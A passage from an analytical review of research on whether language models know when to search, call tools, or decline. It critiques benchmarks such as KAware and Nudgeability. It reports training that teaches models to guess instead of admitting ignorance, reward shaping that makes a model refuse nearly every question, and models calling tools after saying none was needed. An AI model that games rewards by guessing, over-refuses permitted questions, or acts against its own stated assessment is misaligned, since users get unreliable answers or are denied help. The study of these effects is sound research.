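*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds the option of refusing to answer. It samples unaided answers from the frozen starting model and counts a question as known if at least 60% are right. This is stricter than accepting a single correct answer, which could be luck, but it doesn't account for what the model learns later. It also scores the pages that a search returns. The two yes-or-no results for each question determine which of four behaviours is desired: combine memory and search results, rely on the search, rely on memory, or refuse.

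The teacher is a copy of the model with the same weights and a hint in its prompt. The hint contains the model's measured success rate without search, how well its sampled answers agree, the score for the retrieved pages and the behaviour that Feng and colleagues want. They also list the correct answer among the teacher's signals. The student sees only the question, and training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's reasoning word by word. Training also uses a GRPO reward that penalises refusing an answerable question.

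The measure of success is an unreliability rate, which is 1 minus the sum of the answer score and the refusal rate. On the 7B model, the rate was 41.2% with KbSD and 58.0% with KbPO, which has the same four behaviours but no teacher. However, a model that refused every question would have an unreliability rate of zero. The main results give only the combined figure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from refusing questions that the model could have answered.

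The trained model also still made some unnecessary searches. One test question describes HMAS *Platypus* as a ship of the Royal Australian Navy and asks which organisation HMAS *AE1* belonged to. The model searched ten times before giving the answer, which was already in the question.

### Self-knowledge or outside labels

In all three methods, the information about what the model can do alone comes from outside the model, from a program that compares its attempts with an answer key. KbSD goes furthest, because the result is included in its teacher's prompt. The model could still gain self-knowledge this way, just as students learn from marked exams which subjects they are weak in. After training, the labels are no longer available, and the model has to decide whether to search based on the question and its own internal state. It could have learned to recognise questions that it can answer,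 or only questions that look easy.

Tang and colleagues' results for individual tests hint at the second. The 7B model trained with SAAS searched on 29% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer alone, but on 78% of such questions in MuSiQue, a hard multi-hop test. A model that knew exactly which questions it could answer would rarely search on either. However, the model can answer few MuSiQue questions without search, and if many of those correct answers were lucky, searching was the right choice.

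Few studies test search agents on unfamiliar kinds of question. SAAS trained on two of its seven test datasets, and the model searched needlessly about as often on the other five, so what it learned about when to search transfers between datasets. But all seven datasets consist of questions with short factual answers that can be found in Wikipedia. KbSD also reduced unreliability on two sets of harder research tasks that it didn't train on. With the 7B model, unreliability fell from 56.3% to 41.1% on FRAMES and from 71.9% to 41.7% on GAIA, though a model that had become more willing to refuse questions in general would show the same drop.

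A sharper test would train two different models with the same method and compare them only on questions that exactly one of them can answer without search. If each model searched less on the questions that it alone can answer, general difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

### Questions with no answer

Unanswerable questions are hard for a search agent because more searching can't find an answer, and the right response is to decline. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out essential information, such as which Georgia is meant.

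Nine models from 2024 and 2025 were tested with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share that models rightly declined fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, so merely having search does modest harm to most models.

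When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones. Models declined 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant page seemed to support some answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant page indicated that there was no answer. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what models retrieved. Telling six of the models that they could decline raised the rate at which they did so from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points, so the tendency to answer unanswerable questions is partly a default that a prompt can change.

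Outcome-only training has a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered their test questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of those questions before training, but only 3% to 14%, depending on the run, after 100 steps of the Search-R1 recipe. The reward is zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. Training mostly removed refusals that had little to do with the evidence, since every model they tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

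Even a small reward advantage for refusing over answering wrongly can make a model refuse too often. Suppose that all eight attempts at a question fail, with two refusals scoring 0 and six wrong answers scoring −λ. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so the refusals get +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whatever the size of λ. With λ at only 0.1, Yang and colleagues saw refusals of answerable questions reach 61% to 79% within 50 steps. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave refusals a fixed reward of 0.05 in a model that had no prior search training, and it refused 99.9% of questions, probably for the same reason.

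Zhang and colleagues then set the refusal reward separately for each question, using the success rate *p* of an earlier version of the model that never refused. The base reward for refusing is 1 − *p*^γ, and a further adjustment discourages the model from refusing too often or too rarely. With γ at 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than the base reward for refusing when *p* is above about 0.25. In a model that had first learned from worked search examples, refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2% and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have lowered accuracy by about ten points instead of 2.3, so the model was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. However, it decides after reading the search results, so it may be judging the pages as much as its own knowledge.

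## What models say they need and what they call

A search log shows whether a model searched, but not whether it would have said it needed to. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called KAware to compare the two. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 need outside tools throughout and 398, such as translating or summarising a text, need none. In the other 368, some steps need a tool and some don't.

Eighteen models were each tested in two ways. In one, the model read the task and a list of tools it couldn't call, and marked each tool as essential, or as unnecessary because the model's own abilities were enough. In the other, the model received the task and the tools without being asked to mark them, and could call any of them.

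### Scoring overlap

Li and colleagues score both tests by Jaccard similarity, the number of tools in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a task requires a weather lookup and an email tool. Asked which tools it needs, the model names those two and a calendar, so it scores 2/3. When free to act, it calls only the weather lookup and scores 1/2.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 0.57. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. (In the benchmark, Li and colleagues average each score over a group of tasks before combining them.)

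On tasks that need no tools, naming or calling none scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so the two scores are the percentage of these tasks on which the model named no tool and the percentage on which it called none. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Tools needed: named | Tools needed: called | None needed: named none | None needed: called none | None needed: combined | None needed: passed |
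|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.56 | 81.45 | 94.22 | 58.54 | 72.22 | 60.80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.96 | 93.92 | 68.09 | 32.66 | 44.15 | 86.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98.39 | 96.24 | 44.72 | 14.45 | 21.84 | 96.23% |
| GPT-4o | 99.41 | 83.87 | 24.37 | 46.48 | 31.98 | 59.30% |
| Qwen3-max | 98.82 | 95.94 | 13.32 | 18.59 | 15.52 | 95.98% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 98.71 | 57.26 | 8.04 | 45.48 | 13.66 | 90.45% |

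All 18 models scored above 96 for naming the right tools when tools were needed. When none was needed, 15 of the 18 still named at least one on more than half of the tasks.

The high scores in the first column mean little, because the list in the main test seems to contain only tools that belong to the task. A model that marked every tool as essential would score 100 on tasks that need them all, about 50 on a mixed task that needs one of two, and zero on tasks that need none. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored close to this, at 98.71, 53.44 and 8.04. GPT-5 scored 96.56, 85.96 and 94.22, so it could tell the three kinds of task apart. In an additional test with ten distractor tools, models were less accurate on all three kinds of task, both in which tools they said they needed and in which they called.

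### Whether the stated need predicts the call

Li and colleagues also report how often each model was right on both tests, one, or neither. For tasks that need no tool, those figures show how often each model called a tool after saying it needed one and after saying it didn't.

| Model | Called a tool, having said none was needed | Called a tool, having named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 43% |
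| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 58% |
| Qwen3-max | 55% | 86% |

For the first three models, whether a model said it needed a tool barely predicted whether it called one. (GPT-5's 43% is based on only 23 tasks.) Task structure was a better predictor for GPT-5. It called a tool on 70% of the tasks made of several independent parts, although it had said that 98% of them needed none. It called one on under 30% of the other tasks.

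Li and colleagues treat a call after a "none needed" answer as a failure to act on knowledge, but a model could give that answer and still make the call without contradiction, because the two prompts set different standards. Under the first, the model should mark a tool only if it is essential. The second gives no reason to avoid a tool that is merely handy, and since calls carry no penalty here, the decision rule favours even a marginally useful one.

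Wu and colleagues found a similarly loose link between stated need and search calls when they asked models whether they needed help, without mentioning tools. GPT-OSS-120B's calls mostly matched its stated need, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

### Overuse and underuse

One minus the Jaccard score equals overuse, the share of the combined set that the model added needlessly, plus underuse, the share that it missed. In the example above, naming the calendar is an overuse of 1/3, and skipping the email tool is an underuse of 1/2. The published breakdown adds up for nearly every model, with small discrepancies mainly in two models discussed below.

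Li and colleagues report that errors are almost all underuse when tools are needed and all overuse when none is. Much of this follows from the design, because a model can't miss a tool on a task that needs none, and it has few wrong tools to choose on a task that needs everything on the list. The size of the errors is still informative. Qwen3-235B's instruct version and DeepSeek-R1 named nearly every necessary tool but often failed to call them when acting, with underuse of 0.43 and 0.44.

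Only the mixed tasks allow both underuse and overuse. On these, GPT-4o's stated needs had an underuse of 0.003 and an overuse of 0.46, so it said it needed nearly everything. Its calls had an underuse of 0.34 and an overuse of 0.29. GPT-5's stated needs were far more accurate (underuse 0.10, overuse 0.04), but its calls were about as inaccurate as GPT-4o's (underuse 0.37, overuse 0.27). Some of the missed calls may not reflect poor judgement, since in a chain of dependent steps one failed call can prevent the next.

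### A fixed rubric as the answer key

Li and colleagues say that KAware measures self-awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell what it can solve alone. But they never measured what each model could solve alone. A rubric decides which tools count as external, and it asks whether a tool

- changes something in the world, such as sending an email;
- reads private data;
- needs current data;
- handles more data than fits in the context;
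- does heavy computation;
- works with a medium that language models don't handle.

A single "yes" is enough to classify the tool as external. The same answer key applies to all 18 models, so a model could score 100 by knowing what language models in general can't do, without knowing anything about itself.

The rubric is reliable for private or current data, because no model can recall today's weather. It is doubtful for computation, which a strong model may do without a tool, and for tasks that supposedly need no tool. A weak model that translates badly may be right to call a translation tool, but the call would count as overuse under KAware. Li and colleagues acknowledge that which tasks need a tool will change as models improve, but this also differs between models today.

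GPT-5 failed 39% of the tasks it was supposed to manage alone, while Qwen3-max called a tool on 81% of them and passed 96%. Li and colleagues present Qwen3-max as a case of high success hiding poor self-awareness. Across the 18 models, though, those that did more of these tasks without a tool tended to have lower pass rates (a correlation of about −0.77, calculated from their results). If the tools helped, many of the calls judged needless were worth making.

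The marking could also be at fault. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each passed between 58.5% and 60.8% of these tasks, which is suspiciously close for models of such different ability. The judge, GPT-4.1, is given the record of calls as well as the answer, so it may favour answers that look like tool output. Two of the tested models also helped to build the test. GPT-5 wrote and ran the tasks, and GPT-4.1 checked their quality.

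One quality check discards any question that a model could answer from its training data. If applied as written to the tasks that need no tool, it would have kept only those that GPT-4.1 rated as unanswerable from training data. The paper describes no separate check for these tasks.

Three annotators agreed with the labels on 90% of 400 sampled tools and 96% of 141 sampled tasks. They used the same rubric, so their agreement shows that the labels follow it consistently, but not that the rubric fits any particular model.

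### Need measured on each model

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as needing a tool if the model being tested gets it wrong at least once in ten unaided attempts. This replaces the fixed key with labels specific to each model. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed a tool for 14% and Llama 3.2 3B for 52%, so no single set of labels could suit both.

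This standard is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, so the question would often count as needing a calculator. The standard is nearly the reverse of AKBE's rule, under which one success in eight tries counted as knowing the answer.

Models' decisions to call a tool disagreed with their measured need for one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the arithmetic problems it always got right without it. Llama 3.2 3B called it on 25% of the problems it needed help with and 31% of those it didn't. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B's main error was instead failing to call a tool when it needed one.

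Cheng and colleagues also asked each model whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, before letting it answer in the same conversation. They compared the replies with measured need, which is based on each model's own abilities, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four models scored 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B said "no" every time, and the other three scored between −0.04 and 0.19. These are small models, but their replies were a very poor guide to when they needed a tool.

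The models' tool calls mostly matched what they had said they needed, with mismatches on 2% to 20% of the arithmetic problems. But asking first changed whether they called a tool on 18% to 49% of those problems. Li and colleagues avoided this effect by asking separately, but that meant comparing two answers the model never had to reconcile.

The models' internal activity was a better guide to whether they needed a tool than their replies were. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict measured need, then used its predictions to force or block the call. On held-out arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that models recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it when deciding whether to call one.

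The Qwen figure overstates how much the classifier helped, because that model needed the calculator so rarely that never calling it would have cut the mismatches to about 14%. For Llama, never calling it would have left them at about 41%, so the classifier did help there. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses as a belief about itself. In arithmetic, the length of a sum is a good guide to its difficulty, and the signal was weaker on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about how hard they are.

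### Instruct and thinking versions

KAware includes three pairs of models in which one version answers straight away ("instruct") and the other writes out its reasoning first ("thinking"). The table lists each instruct score before the thinking score.

| Pair | Combined score, all tasks | None needed: named none | None needed: called none | Tools needed: called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 42.43 → 50.54 | 8.04 → 24.62 | 45.48 → 18.93 | 57.26 → 97.19 |
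| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.34 → 55.68 | 29.15 → 44.72 | 22.99 → 14.45 | 92.58 → 96.24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.72 → 56.92 | 39.45 → 39.95 | 21.86 → 22.36 | 94.46 → 95.86 |

All three combined scores rise with thinking, which Li and colleagues suggest lets a model check whether a task exceeds its abilities. The separate columns only partly support this explanation. In the first two pairs, the thinking version was better at saying that it needed no tool, yet it called tools more often. The largest gain, in Qwen3-235B, came mostly from calling tools when the task required them. A greater tendency to call tools would explain the last two columns without any improvement in self-knowledge.

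Only the Qwen3-235B pair bears on reasoning training, and its two versions also differ in other ways. Alibaba announced in July 2025 that it would train instruct and thinking models separately, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. Qwen's model card for the thinking version also lists better tool use among its improvements. KAware lists each of the other two pairs under a single model name, so each probably compares one trained model with its reasoning switched on and off.

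The thinking versions also seem to lack scores for some tasks. Based on the published percentages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking has scores for only 194 of the 368 mixed tasks, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B has scores for 255 of the 310 tasks that need tools. If the missing scores are from runs that broke down, both models' reported scores are too high.

A more controlled comparison also points to models' readiness to call tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, which was withheld. Models were supposed to say that they lacked the tool, and inventing one or misusing an irrelevant one counted as an error. When an irrelevant tool was available, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking raised its error rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. When no tool was available, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of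 four requests.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on tool tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to reason before acting. When no tool was available, the error rate was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training without reasoning and 90.2% after training with it. The model trained with reasoning also learned the training task much better, earning a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so its higher error rate may partly reflect how much it learned. Training on grade-school mathematics without tools also raised the error rate.

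## Inserting a sentence of confidence or doubt before the decision

When a model says it needs no tool and then calls one, its self-estimate may have had no influence on the decision. Cheng and colleagues could read both the need for a tool and the coming call from models' internal activity, but that doesn't show whether one affects the other. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested for an effect in eleven reasoning models by writing a self-estimate into each model's reasoning and recording what it did next.

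Saxena and Upadhyay separate three questions about any signal of self-doubt. The first is where it comes from, which could be the model's own words, its output probabilities, its internal activity or a separate predictor. The second is how the model receives it, for example as a number, a special token or a sentence. The third is whether it changes what the model does. The model's behavior might not change after an accurate signal, or might change a great deal after a baseless one. They wrote the signal themselves, always as one English sentence, so their experiments test only its effect on the decision.

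### Two continuations of the same reasoning

Saxena and Upadhyay ran each model with a tool available and kept its written reasoning up to the point where it was about to stop. They then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. It could reason further before answering or calling the tool. The text before the inserted sentence was identical in both cases, so any systematic difference between the continuations comes from that sentence.

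One question was whether Gandhi watched the TV show *Bonanza*. Qwen3 had worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959, and concluded that the answer was false. After the sentence of doubt was inserted, it wrote that it would confirm this with a web search, and called the tool.

The questions came from two sets. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the tool was a web search. MuSiQue has questions that chain two facts. Its prompts already contained the relevant passages, and the tool only picked out the most relevant one. Nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families attempted about 1,000 questions from each set, for a total of 18 experiments. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, which the researchers accessed through outside providers, attempted 250 from each.

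A separate run without the tool measured the model's competence. If the model got the question right in that run, it should answer alone. Otherwise, it should call the tool.

### Sensitivity and targeting

Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the model calls after the sentence of doubt, minus the share on which it calls after the sentence of confidence. It is 100 points if the model always calls after doubt and never after confidence, and zero if the sentence has no effect on its calls.

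To measure targeting, meaning which decisions change, Saxena and Upadhyay compare each continuation with what the model did without interruption. A changed decision is well targeted if the new action suits the model's competence on that question. The lift is the share of changed decisions that are well targeted minus the share expected if the same number of changes fell at random on the same pool of questions.

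Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions and fails the other 40. It answers all of them without a call, both with no inserted sentence and with the sentence of confidence. The table shows three ways it might respond to the sentence of doubt.

| Response to doubt | Sensitivity | Well-targeted changes | Expected at random | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls on 20 questions, including 14 it fails | 20 points | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
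| Calls on 20 questions, including 8 it fails | 20 points | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Calls on all 100 | 100 points | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The obedient model in the last row changes its decision on all 100 questions where a change is possible, so choosing 100 of them at random would do exactly as well. The model's response is useful only if it acts on doubt where it would fail and overrides doubt where it would succeed.

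### Large swings on the wrong questions

Inserting a sentence of doubt led to more calls than inserting a sentence of confidence in all 18 open-weight experiments, with a median swing of 20.6 points. For the two larger models, the swing was between 53 and 70 points. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only 2 points above random choice. The table gives six of the 22 experiments.

| Model and questions | Sensitivity | Well-targeted changes | Lift |
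|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 58.2% | +18.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 | 44.1% | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 38.3 | 54.7% | +1.7 |
| Gemma4-E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 | 36.9% | −7.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 | 29.1% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 | 47.7% | −1.1 |

Among the open-weight experiments, the lift was clearly above zero in five and clearly below it in one. In the other twelve, the range of uncertainty included zero. Sensitivity and lift were almost unrelated.

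The most sensitive models have low lift partly because they changed so many decisions that even perfect targeting would have done little better than random choice. Without an inserted sentence, Gemma4-E4B chose to answer 745 MuSiQue questions alone, including 218 it had failed. The inserted sentences changed 653 decisions, nearly all of them to calls after a sentence of doubt. Even if those changes had covered all 218 failures, only about 33% would have been well targeted, compared with 29.5% for random choice. Lift is more informative for models whose decisions shifted moderately, and among those it ranged from clearly useful to harmful.

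Without an inserted sentence, the models chose when to call slightly better than chance. In 17 of the 18 experiments they called more often on questions they had failed than on questions they had solved, by a median of 5.6 points and at most 26.6. A sentence that only made a model more cautious should first add calls on questions where it was already close to calling, and these should include more of its failures. But if the model's own choices carry so little information about its competence, the extra calls can't carry much either. A low lift therefore doesn't show whether a model has a good self-estimate and ignores it or has only a poor one.

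Several controls suggest that the inserted sentence itself causes the swing. Cutting the reasoning and restarting it with nothing inserted changed the call rate by a median of 0.3 points. The swing was usually smaller when the sentence attributed the confidence or doubt to an expert than when it was in the first person. The neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at," gave the weakest support. It usually changed the call rate little, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's call rate on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the sentence of confidence did. That model may be responding partly to any sentence implying that the matter is settled.

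### A free expert who is always right

Saxena and Upadhyay also replaced the tool with an expert that the prompt described as free and always correct. This sets *q* to 1 and *c* to 0 in the decision rule, so the model should call the expert whenever it has any chance of being wrong. The open-weight models still answered 64% to 96% of MuSiQue questions alone. On StrategyQA they answered 19% to 44% alone, except Gemma4-31B, which answered 79%.

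A model loses nothing by answering alone if it is certain to be right, but between 11% and 45% of the questions answered alone were ones the model had failed in its unaided run. Gemma4-E2B answered 83.5% of the MuSiQue questions alone and had failed 45.1% of those, so it passed up guaranteed help on more than a third of all the questions.

Offering models a perfect expert didn't generally make them call for help more often. They called the expert more often than the ordinary tool in eight of the 18 experiments, and the median change in call rate was a fall of 1.5 points. They were slightly better at choosing when to call, as the median gap in call rates between failed and solved questions rose from 5.4 to 10.2 points. The models may give little weight to how good the help is, or they may have discounted the claim that the expert was perfect, which they couldn't check because the experimenters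 never carried out any call.

### Luck in the competence labels

A single unaided run is a noisy label, especially for yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time. The median unaided accuracy on StrategyQA was 75.8%. If a model with that accuracy either knew each answer or guessed, it would have known about 52% of the answers and guessed another 24% correctly. Nearly a third of the questions counted as solved would then be lucky guesses, and a call on any of them would count as a mistake.

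The labels also changed between runs. When the model was offered a tool but answered without it, 8.9% of its previously right answers became wrong and 13.9% of its wrong ones became right. Some of these changes come from the different prompt and some from instability in the answers. Noise of this size would make a real lift look smaller but wouldn't hide a large one.

No call was carried out, so nobody knows whether the calls would have helped. On MuSiQue, the tool would have returned a passage the model already had, so answering alone may often have been the better choice, even on questions the model got wrong. The results cover only question answering, not code interpreters or subagents.

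### Sentences chosen by a probe

Unlike an experimenter's sentence of doubt, the sentences inserted in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) were connected to whether the model was likely to fail. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict from the question whether the model would fail without a tool. If the probe predicted success, they began the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise they began it with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. The model continued from there and could still do the opposite.

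The 2,250 test tasks ranged from easy ones, such as small sums and the capital of France, to trillion-scale arithmetic and facts about invented places. Averaged over six models, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. A prompt telling the models that tools were expensive cut nearly as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe mostly cut calls where they were less needed, removing 0.66 per easy task and 0.24 per hard one. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

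To complement the *Nudgeability* design, Sun and colleagues also kept the inserted sentences the same and varied the signal used to choose between them. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% when the probe chose the sentence, 87.1% when the choice depended on the model's yes-or-no reply about whether it could manage alone, and 85.6% when it depended on the probability that the model's first token would open a call.

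Part of the probe's advantage may come from recognising tasks that look hard. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, reached 82.2% with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original. Sun and colleagues accept that their probe may depend on surface signs of difficulty. When they applied it without retraining to six sets of ordinary factual questions, its AUROC fell from 0.95 on their own tasks to between 0.67 and 0.80.

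On those factual questions, they report up to 56% fewer searches with no loss of accuracy, after retraining the probe on each set. The 56% comes from a multi-hop set on which Qwen3-4B made 670 searches by default and 297 with the probe. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory also cut searches to 312, with accuracy within half a point of the default. Most of the saving could therefore come from fewer repeat searches rather than from choosing which questions to search. Accuracy with the probe was 3.2 points higher than with the mandatory prompt, a difference of eight questions out of 250.

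The inserted sentence also affected some models more than others. It hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B, whose total number of calls stayed between 2,804 and 2,976 as Sun and colleagues moved the probe's cut-off across its range. When they instead forced the model to start a call or a final answer, the total fell from 3,609 to 366, but accuracy fell from 79.0% to 33.9%. Some of that drop in accuracy may have come from making the model answer before it could reason.

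### Routing outside the model

Letting a program make the decision avoids the problem of obedience. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models to follow each answer with one of two new tokens, meaning confident or unconfident. They labelled the training examples by whether the model's own answers were right. They excluded the text of wrong answers from the training loss, so that the model learned to mark errors without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. When the score falls below a cut-off, a program sends the question to a larger model.

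With Llama 3 8B as the small model, sending 39% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to Llama 3 70B was enough to match the larger model's accuracy on the full test. Using the answer probabilities of a fine-tuned small model instead required sending 90%, even though those probabilities had a better Brier score (0.206 against 0.320, where lower is better). Routing depends on discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which the Brier score reflects only in part.

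The 39% figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for the task but not the large one. The figure also depends on training with similar questions. After training on a different test, OpenbookQA, the same small model had to send 70% of the MMLU questions. Chuang and colleagues describe the loss from training on a different test as slight, which is true of their other small model (70% to 75%) but not this one.

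These tokens rate an existing answer, so the small model has to attempt an answer every time. Deciding beforehand avoids that computation but gives the predictor less information. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that internal activity after an answer predicts correctness better than activity before it, and that which of the two a system should use depends on the resources the available actions require.

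Wu and colleagues used their classifiers of need to decide which questions should get a limited number of tool calls. With calls on at most 40% of questions, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.78 on descriptions of people and places, compared with 0.74 when it chose for itself. However, they scored the model's own choices by keeping its first calls until the budget ran out, so the model had no chance to rank the questions. Mistral Small 3.1 chose to call a calculator on 5% of word problems with large numbers and scored 0.51. The classifier raised its calculator use to 43% of those problems, but its score fell to 0.43.

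The classifier predicted only whether the model needed help, and more calculator calls made this model's answers worse. *ReLope* (2026) describes a similar problem in passing image questions from a small model to GPT-4.1. Better prediction of the small model's errors didn't always raise accuracy as much as expected, because GPT-4.1 sometimes replaced a right answer from the small model with a wrong one.

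## Accepting or declining tasks when failure is costly

An agent that doubts it can answer a question can often pass it to a tool or a stronger model. Sometimes there is nobody to pass it to, and the agent can only attempt the task or decline it. If success earns *W*, failure costs *L* and declining earns nothing, an attempt is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. As in the earlier rule for penalised wrong answers, the agent should accept only if

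*p* > *L* / (*W* + *L*)

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on this decision. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from GPT-4o and Llama 3 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Predictions on 1,140 coding tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks with automatic tests. Each model read a task and, without solving it, estimated its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. The prompt warned that a failure later would be a very costly mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

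In the experiment that showed the overconfidence mentioned earlier, stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident and also seemed to rank tasks better. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. But most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment and the next one. Otherwise a model could have solved the task in its reasoning before giving an estimate, and the estimate would no longer be a prediction. The results therefore don't cover reasoning models as people normally use them.

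### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it had to state its chance of success and accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the threshold for accepting was 0.5. Earlier offers, solutions and outcomes stayed in the model's context, so it could learn from them.

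Half of the contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

(*a* − *b*) / 2

A perfect predictor has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and earns $0.50. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel. A model that declines every contract, or accepts a random third of them, also earns nothing. A model profits only if it accepts solvable contracts more often than unsolvable ones.

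By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) had learned to decline about half of the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Both models had received a prompt stating that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards.

Sonnet's profit rose although its AUROC didn't. It could already rank the contracts to some extent, but the ranking had little effect on profit while it accepted most of them. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on solvable tasks and 70% on unsolvable ones. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts both kinds and earns nothing, but raising the cut-off to 80% earns it the full $0.50 with the same estimates.

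The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models got worse at ranking the contracts as they gained experience. After eight contracts, about half of them unsolvable, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

The choice of tasks limits what the game can reveal about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the solvable contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. (For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced only the tasks that didn't fit those models.) This selection left out 676 tasks that only some models could solve, and those are the tasks where a model needs to know its own limits. A model could do well in the game with just a good sense of how hard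 a task is for language models in general.

### Decisions that fit the model's own estimates

A model can lose money because its estimates of its chance of success are wrong or because it doesn't act on them. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the losses came from wrong estimates, and that the models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates.

They grouped the decisions by the model's profit at the time, which could range from −$8 to $8. Within each group, they looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

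They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. A rational agent whose estimate is exactly at its cut-off *t* doesn't mind whether it accepts or declines. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having a profit of *w* dollars, then

*t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the other values can then be calculated one by one. If the cut-off at zero profit is 0.7, for example, *u*(−1) is −2.33, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse and had a *u* that rose with profit, as a rational agent's should.

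The second step is weaker evidence than it seems. The equation can be rearranged as

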